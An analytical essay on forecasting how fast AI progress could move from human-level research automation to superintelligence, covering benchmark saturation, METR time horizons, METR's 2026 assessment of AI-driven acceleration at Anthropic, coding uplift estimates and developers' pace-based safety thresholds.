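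Revenue is easier to measure, and it had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The forecasters also had to guess how much revenue an AC would bring in.

Kokotajlo estimated the inputs for all three anchors before calculating the results. The anchors gave nearly the same date for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. But he made all the estimates himself, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously influenced the estimates.

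In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. The larger shift came in November, when Lifland and colleagues took account of new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. They forecast full automation of AI research in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

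## How quickly past and recent milestones were passed

Some milestone intervals are already over, so observers can date them instead of forecasting them. The longest records come from games. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, studied how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pieces on Go, draughts and image classification give most of these figures:

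| Task | Range | Time to cross it | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years | About 11 years to the best program of 2020 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years (at least 33) | 13 years to perfect play |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years | 3 years to the best program of 2020 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years | Not given |
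| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years | 5 years to the best program of 2020 |

The longest interval is about sixteen times the shortest, partly because "beginner" means different things in different tasks. In chess, the range runs from a rating of about 800 to 2882, the highest ever recorded for a human, and a program enters that range almost as soon as it can play. In ImageNet, the "untrained" person has spent a lifetime recognising objects and only has to learn the categories. Programs needed more than 14 years to match that person, and three more to match a trained one. Measured from the start of that work, the interval for image classification would be more than 17 years, not much shorter than StarCraft's.

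AI systems also crossed these ranges in different eras. Draughts programs became superhuman in 1994, after decades of work by small research teams on slow computers. Image classifiers crossed the range of human performance between about 2012 and 2015, when funding and computing power were growing rapidly. Some of the dates are also rough. For example, AI Impacts could date beginner-level Go only to sometime before 1987.

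These histories suggest that the human range is not always so narrow that AI will cross it almost at once. But people made all the improvements. The intervals therefore show how fast AI progressed without helping to design its successors, which is the feedback that produces short takeoffs in the models of Davidson and the AI Futures Project.

### Tests that last about a year

Recent benchmarks have stayed useful for much less time. When the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the news site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

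ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, may have been passed in only eight months. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so whether AI has passed this milestone depends on which setup counts.

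Human ability set both ends of the range that chess programs took half a century to cover, but designers choose where a benchmark starts and ends. They usually pick problems that current models fail, so the benchmark starts just above the level of the best AI. How long it lasts then depends on how widely its problems vary in difficulty. Passing a benchmark within a year therefore doesn't mean that AI now advances as far in a year as chess programs did in half a century.

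Suppose an AI can solve every problem that takes people up to a certain time and none that take longer, and that this limit doubles every four months. Its score on a test whose problems take people between four and eight hours would rise from 0% to 100% in four months. At the same rate of improvement, that rise would take 20 months on a test whose problems take between 15 minutes and eight hours.

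A saturated test also gives only a lower bound on ability, and only for the kind of problem it contains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one employer, but its tasks are closer than any exam to what milestones such as TED-AI require.

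### The time horizon

A continuous measure can track progress without waiting for AIs to reach the top score on a particular test. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR has people attempt a set of software tasks and measures each task's length by the average time of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the AI's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

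*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but followed a similar trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* noted faster growth, but not the very large jumps he had thought possible. METR (2026) then revised its set of tasks, which made the recent trend even steeper.

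| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Early 2026 | 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland) |

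The choice of tasks considerably affects the estimated time between milestones. If two milestones are ten doublings apart, AI needs about 4.5 years to get from one to the other at the old doubling time of 165 days, but about 3.6 years at 131 days.

By early 2026, METR was also running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly progress overtook her forecast. In mid-January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

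Going from 5 hours to 12 is about one and a quarter doublings, or one every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model, Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have barely grown or doubled nearly four times. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, to bracket an AI's ability METR needs both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

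In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Levels, slopes and real work

Uncertainty about the time horizon affects estimates of the time between milestones less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reworked analysis.

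Multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. The interval between two horizons stays the same because both dates move by the same amount.

An error that grows with task length would change the interval. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it had, METR's times for the long tasks would be shorter than a typical engineer's, and AI's time horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

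Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty for an AI and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If AI took equally long over the two steps, METR's chart would show a straight line even though underlying ability grew faster during the second. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the relation was close to linear, so the problem is smaller for recent models.

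Naam (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on AI's performance at real work inside the companies, and the tasks it can handle there are far shorter than benchmark-based time horizons suggest. A reconstruction based on the Epoch Capabilities Index put the leading 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the same models are compared on both sides.

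Some of that gap is unsurprising, since METR's original paper already found much weaker performance on messier tasks. Naam discusses another possible cause, which is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of them were, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The length of a takeoff depends less on the size of the ratio than on whether it is changing. A constant ratio would delay every milestone by a similar amount and leave the intervals between them unchanged. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap would lengthen the intervals, but this evidence covers only four months at one company.

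### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years, close to the 15 that the AI Futures Project had used in August. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but this one took about two.

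A single jump between two releases is weak evidence for a steeper slope, because new models arrive in steps, and a step can come early without changing the long-run average. The AI Futures Project models the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. A steady 15 points a year therefore means effective compute is growing exponentially, and a sustained 30 points a year would mean it was multiplying each year by the square of its former annual factor. The group adds that it is becoming harder to defend treating training compute as a single number that determines capability.

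### Scoring reality against a dated scenario

*AI 2027* offers a different kind of yardstick because it put dates on many events at once, including benchmark scores, company revenue and the size of data centres. Its authors write down a concrete path, wait, check how fast real events are moving along it and then stretch or compress the rest of the path to match:

pace = scenario time covered / calendar time elapsed

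OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, taking about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February. The individual results varied widely:

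- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **SWE-bench Verified**, a test of fixing real software, was well behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **The 80% time horizon** grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

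The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category gives a pace between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario's schedule. Over the six months since the scenario was published, that is a pace of about 83%.

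In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that raised their estimate of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. If the 65% and 75% are both averages since publication, progress in the first half of 2026 must have run at about 90% of the scenario's pace. But some of the apparent speed-up may come from a change in what the group counted. The August evaluation dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slower than predicted, and the late-2025 predictions on computing power, where it had mostly kept up.

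### Rescaling the dates

To turn a pace into a forecast, the graders divide the time between publication and the scenario's date by the pace:

real date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

*AI 2027* has the Superhuman Coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after about 31 months, in late October 2027.

The AI Futures Project's own calculation gives mid-2027 for the Automated Coder (AC). The figures differ because the group started from a different scenario date, the beginning of 2027. In its footnote, the group extends the 21 months between publication and that date to 28 months, which gives about 1 August 2027. An earlier starting date suits AC because it is the less demanding milestone, but the original scenario has no date for it.

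| Pace | Event due at the start of 2027 | Event due in March 2027 | A takeoff lasting 12 months in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 | 20 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | 18 months |
| 70% | October 2027 | December 2027 | 17 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | 16 months |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | 13 months |

The last column is the least reliable, because it assumes that whatever slowed progress before the takeoff will slow the takeoff by the same proportion. Progress in 2025 depended mostly on people and chips, whereas the length of a takeoff depends heavily on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. In February the group's rescaled takeoff ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median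 for the length of the takeoff was then about one year, half the length of that adjusted takeoff.

Above all, the method assumes that the scenario has the right events, order and spacing. A rival scenario that made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 but placed AC at the start of 2032 would also score 75%. Rescaling would then put AC in April 2034 instead of August 2027, and we couldn't use the score to decide which date to believe.

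If events happen out of order, a scenario may have the wrong structure. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project graded this as a miss in August because it had seen no sign of consolidation. But if events are unfolding at 75% of the scenario's speed, those from mid-2026 would not be due until about December, so the grade may have been premature.

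A more serious difficulty is that different measures can imply different paces. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was much further behind the scenario than the group's other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of what that contribution had been in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that if METR's new estimates for Anthropic were right, the contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. In that case, a single pace couldn't describe progress, which would be behind the scenario on most measures but ahead on the one that matters most for the length of the takeoff.

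## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

A faster pace of progress can mean very different things for takeoff, depending on its cause. Suppose a company used to double the computing power of its largest training run every year and now quadruples it. If computing power alone drives its progress, its AI now improves at twice the historical rate. But unless chips get much cheaper, a company spending $1 billion on a training run today would need to spend $1 trillion on one in five years, and the extra speed ends when investors stop paying for it.

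The second company spends no more than before, but its AI now does much of the research. Each improvement makes the AI better at research, so the extra speed can last, and it can grow if the feedback is strong enough.

Benchmark scores could look the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires information from inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had that kind of access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during this period and declined it, and a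 colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Comparison | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
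| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

A speedup of 1.9x means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

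The estimate also depends on models that the public has not seen. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump, with its model Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, a view that the released models alone could support. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7x that Anthropic had published with an earlier model to about 1.9x.

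METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

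Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the matter.

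The doubling comes from a benchmark trend with a published error range, while the 80% is the judgment of people who saw confidential data and who call it substantially uncertain. Both numbers apply to well-specified tasks, where an AI's success is easy to score, and METR does not know how well they apply to messier work.

### From "twice as fast" to a factor of 1.7

To compare METR's findings with a forecast, we need the part of the speedup that AI caused. Suppose that AI and all the other causes each multiply the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

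AI's factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The other causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2.

One could also treat the contributions to the extra speed as additive. The pace has risen from 1 to 2, with AI adding 0.8 and everything else adding 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. A multiplier of 1.8 would be too high because it measures AI's contribution against the old pace of 1 and leaves out the 0.2 from other causes, which would remain without AI.

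The two rules give similar answers, and METR's uncertainty about the inputs matters much more:

| Overall pace | AI's share | AI's factor (multiplying) | AI's factor (adding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2x | 80% | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 2x | 50% | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 3x | 80% | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The two figures also cover different periods, because the doubling is an average over the year since October 2025 and the 80% describes the end of that year. If AI's help grew during the year, the pace in October 2026 was above the average, and 1.7 is too low for that month.

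### Could something else explain the acceleration?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing page of short posts, that Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from an older improvement. The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The faster rise came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

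Each company has doubled its pace once. If reasoning models and AI assistance had each caused a separate doubling, we might expect the leading company to be moving at four times the original pace. Nobody credited AI assistance for the doubling at OpenAI, because AI agents were then too weak to help much.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. In April, Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. But the analysis came out six months before the end of the period METR studied, so it cannot rule out that AI contributed later.

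The lower estimate of 1.4x for all developers fits nostalgebraist's explanation well, because it suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. METR agrees that AI was not the only cause at the beginning. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about why progress was still fast in October 2026, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. A late gain from reasoning models should leave Anthropic's scores rising along a straight line at the new, steeper slope, while growing help from AI should make the line keep steepening. A year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which is happening.

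Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but doubts that it deserves 80% of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Companies also use computing power to test ideas, and when AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to run more tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

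software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and computing power for research both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is less than half.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. Showing that it did so would require figures for its research computing power over time. Anthropic has started to publish some information of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how it allocates computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

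If Tadepalli is right, part of the speedup resembles the speedup at the first of the two hypothetical companies. A company that devotes a quarter of its computing power to experiments can at most quadruple that amount by taking computing power from other uses. After that, it has to buy more chips. The better labour that made the extra experiments worthwhile could still compound, but more slowly than one would expect from a factor of 1.7.

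### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater computing power and organisational investment.

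That report is a reason not to treat the share of code written by AI as a measure of AI's contribution to progress. The two companies may also really differ. AI agents could be more useful in one company's research than in the other's, or Google DeepMind may have had less to gain from late improvements in reasoning.

Google DeepMind's account soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could have become much more helpful since the October report, but the remark gives no baseline or number, so that report remains the better evidence of the company's pace.

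On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, the history of its pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly the company's base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

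Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the loss that better training can still eliminate. If that part of the loss starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.90 and then 0.81, so the first step reduces it by 0.10 and the second by only 0.09. A sevenfold acceleration departs sharply from this usual pattern.

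OpenAI's models are not necessarily improving seven times as fast in general. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not accelerated nearly that much. More computing power, better data and better algorithms all reduce loss, so we can't tell from a falling loss alone which of them caused it. OpenAI's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. This forecast is about AI's contribution, whereas the loss data measure progress from all causes.

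### Coding uplift

The cause would be easier to identify if we could directly measure how much AI helps researchers. The usual starting point is coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. If a programmer does in one day what would take four days without AI, the uplift is 4x.

The easiest method is to ask programmers. In surveys of staff at AI companies, the estimated speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But when METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". People also find it difficult to estimate how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers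 took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

A later study, described in METR's February 2026 progress report, found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks this estimate is too low. Programmers in such a trial must do some tasks without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are the least willing to do so. They may stay out of the study or leave out the tasks on which AI would save the most time.

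Code output can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. A rise in code output also doesn't show that coding is driving progress. A larger model trained with more computing power will score higher on benchmarks and write more code, even if that code does nothing to speed up development of the next model.

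People may also disagree about what an uplift of 4x means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought an uplift of that size was very unlikely at the time and guessed it was about 1.55x.

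This strict kind of uplift is what matters for AI progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much of it would be needed to double Anthropic's overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** AI gets better through both software and training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to more than double its pace to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, which is what one gets if software used to supply between two-thirds and half of all progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
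2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If labour and computing power are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **Allowing for harder problems.** Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, so Cotra settles on roughly 10x.

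Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. The match may be a coincidence, given the poor record of such self-reports. Cotra's second step also assumes that computing power for experiments has not grown faster than before. If it rose in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli argues, the same software speedup would need only two to three times as much labour, before accounting for problems getting harder. A doubling of the overall pace of progress could therefore reflect very different amounts of AI assistance.

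The first step also matters when comparing the result with takeoff models. The progress multiplier in those models usually covers only software, while METR's doubling covers all progress in capabilities. If software used to supply half of that progress and the other half continues at its old rate, an overall factor of 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of about 2.4, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7.

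Kokotajlo has used coding uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. He starts from an uplift of 2x, puts AC at 20x and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the remainder measures what AI adds. After t months,

uplift = 1 + 2^(t/5)

This reaches 20 when 2^(t/5) is 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

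The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Uplift at the start | Months to 20x |
|---|---|
| 1.2x (the top of METR's study) | 33 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's figure) | 21 |
| 4x (the later staff surveys) | 13 |

The growth rate is just as uncertain. Uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x over seven months, so the uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. At that rate, programmers would go from 2x to 20x in just over eight months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is much slower than the surveys imply if taken at face value.

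### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

METR's assessment surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

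The group responded on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a factor of 1.7 put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They reached that view after comparing several methods:

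| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
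| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI's factor is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, which would put SAR sometime in 2027. Cotra also thinks naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so an error in either would shift those dates together. The extrapolations of research taste, staff reports and automation levels leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates would be too late if that speedup is large.

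The February date, only three months after the forecast, deserves particular caution. Filtering a model's runs works well if the model's structure is right and events have followed one of its less likely runs. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 had a factor of at least 1.7 by November. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI's research taste had matched a median researcher's by September 2026. If METR's estimate is too high, or if the model leaves out something important, the filter selects runs that resemble reality for the wrong reason.

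Lifland and colleagues partly tested this by adding a second condition, that AI's factor was 1.2 in May. The forecasts then moved later, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth than those that met only the first. The group had several possible explanations for why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The update also implies a forecast of how long takeoff will last. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, the expert-level milestone, would arrive before 2028. If AC had not arrived by 10 November, TED-AI could arrive before 2028 only if it came less than 14 months after AC. The forecast therefore implies at least the same chance of an interval that short. Getting from TED-AI to superintelligence would take more time.

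These forecasts apply only if companies don't choose to slow down, which some people are urging them to do. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

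### Safety thresholds stated as a pace

Some AI developers' safety policies treat a particular pace of progress as a milestone in its own right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version effective from July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, AI reaches the threshold under two conditions:

- **Pace:** Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
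- **Cause:** the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above twofold was plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

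METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

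The choice of baseline could decide whether the speedup is large enough to meet the condition in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% faster than METR's, a speedup of 1.9x over METR's baseline would be about 1.6x over the policy's. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one way its estimate could be too high. The policy's condition about cause is easier to meet, because it says "plausibly", which is a far weaker standard than proof that AI caused most of the acceleration.

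OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify, whatever the measured pace. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes AI that has helped make progress substantially faster than historical rates, but does not specify how much faster.

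Researchers have used similar thresholds as forecasting targets. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a "3X acceleration of progress" and asked about possible consequences such as unprecedented growth in energy use. METR's central estimate would put Anthropic very close to or past the twofold mark in its own policy, but well short of the threefold and fivefold marks.

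A threshold based on pace measures something closely related to takeoff speed, but a company may confirm only after a delay that it has crossed the threshold. If OpenAI took three months to establish that progress was running at five times the 2024 rate, its AI would by then have advanced as much as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's wording allows an earlier response because it also covers a faster pace that the company expects but has not yet observed.

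## Whether fast early milestones point to a fast takeoff

AI has been passing milestones quickly, so it seems natural to expect that it will also go quickly from human level to superintelligence. Yet fast early progress can be evidence for a gradual takeoff. Here are two made-up paths that reach superintelligence at the same time:

| Milestone | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is useful in research | January 2027 | January 2030 |
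| Human-level AI | January 2029 | July 2031 |
| Superintelligence | January 2032 | January 2032 |
| **Length of takeoff** | **3 years** | **6 months** |

Both paths end in the same month, so the one with the slower finish has to make more of its progress early. Useful research AI in January 2027 would therefore make the gradual path more likely.

How much more likely depends on how strongly each path predicts the milestone. An observer might begin with even odds, and give the milestone an 80% chance of having arrived by now on the gradual path and a 40% chance on the sudden one. If it has arrived,

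P(gradual | milestone) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

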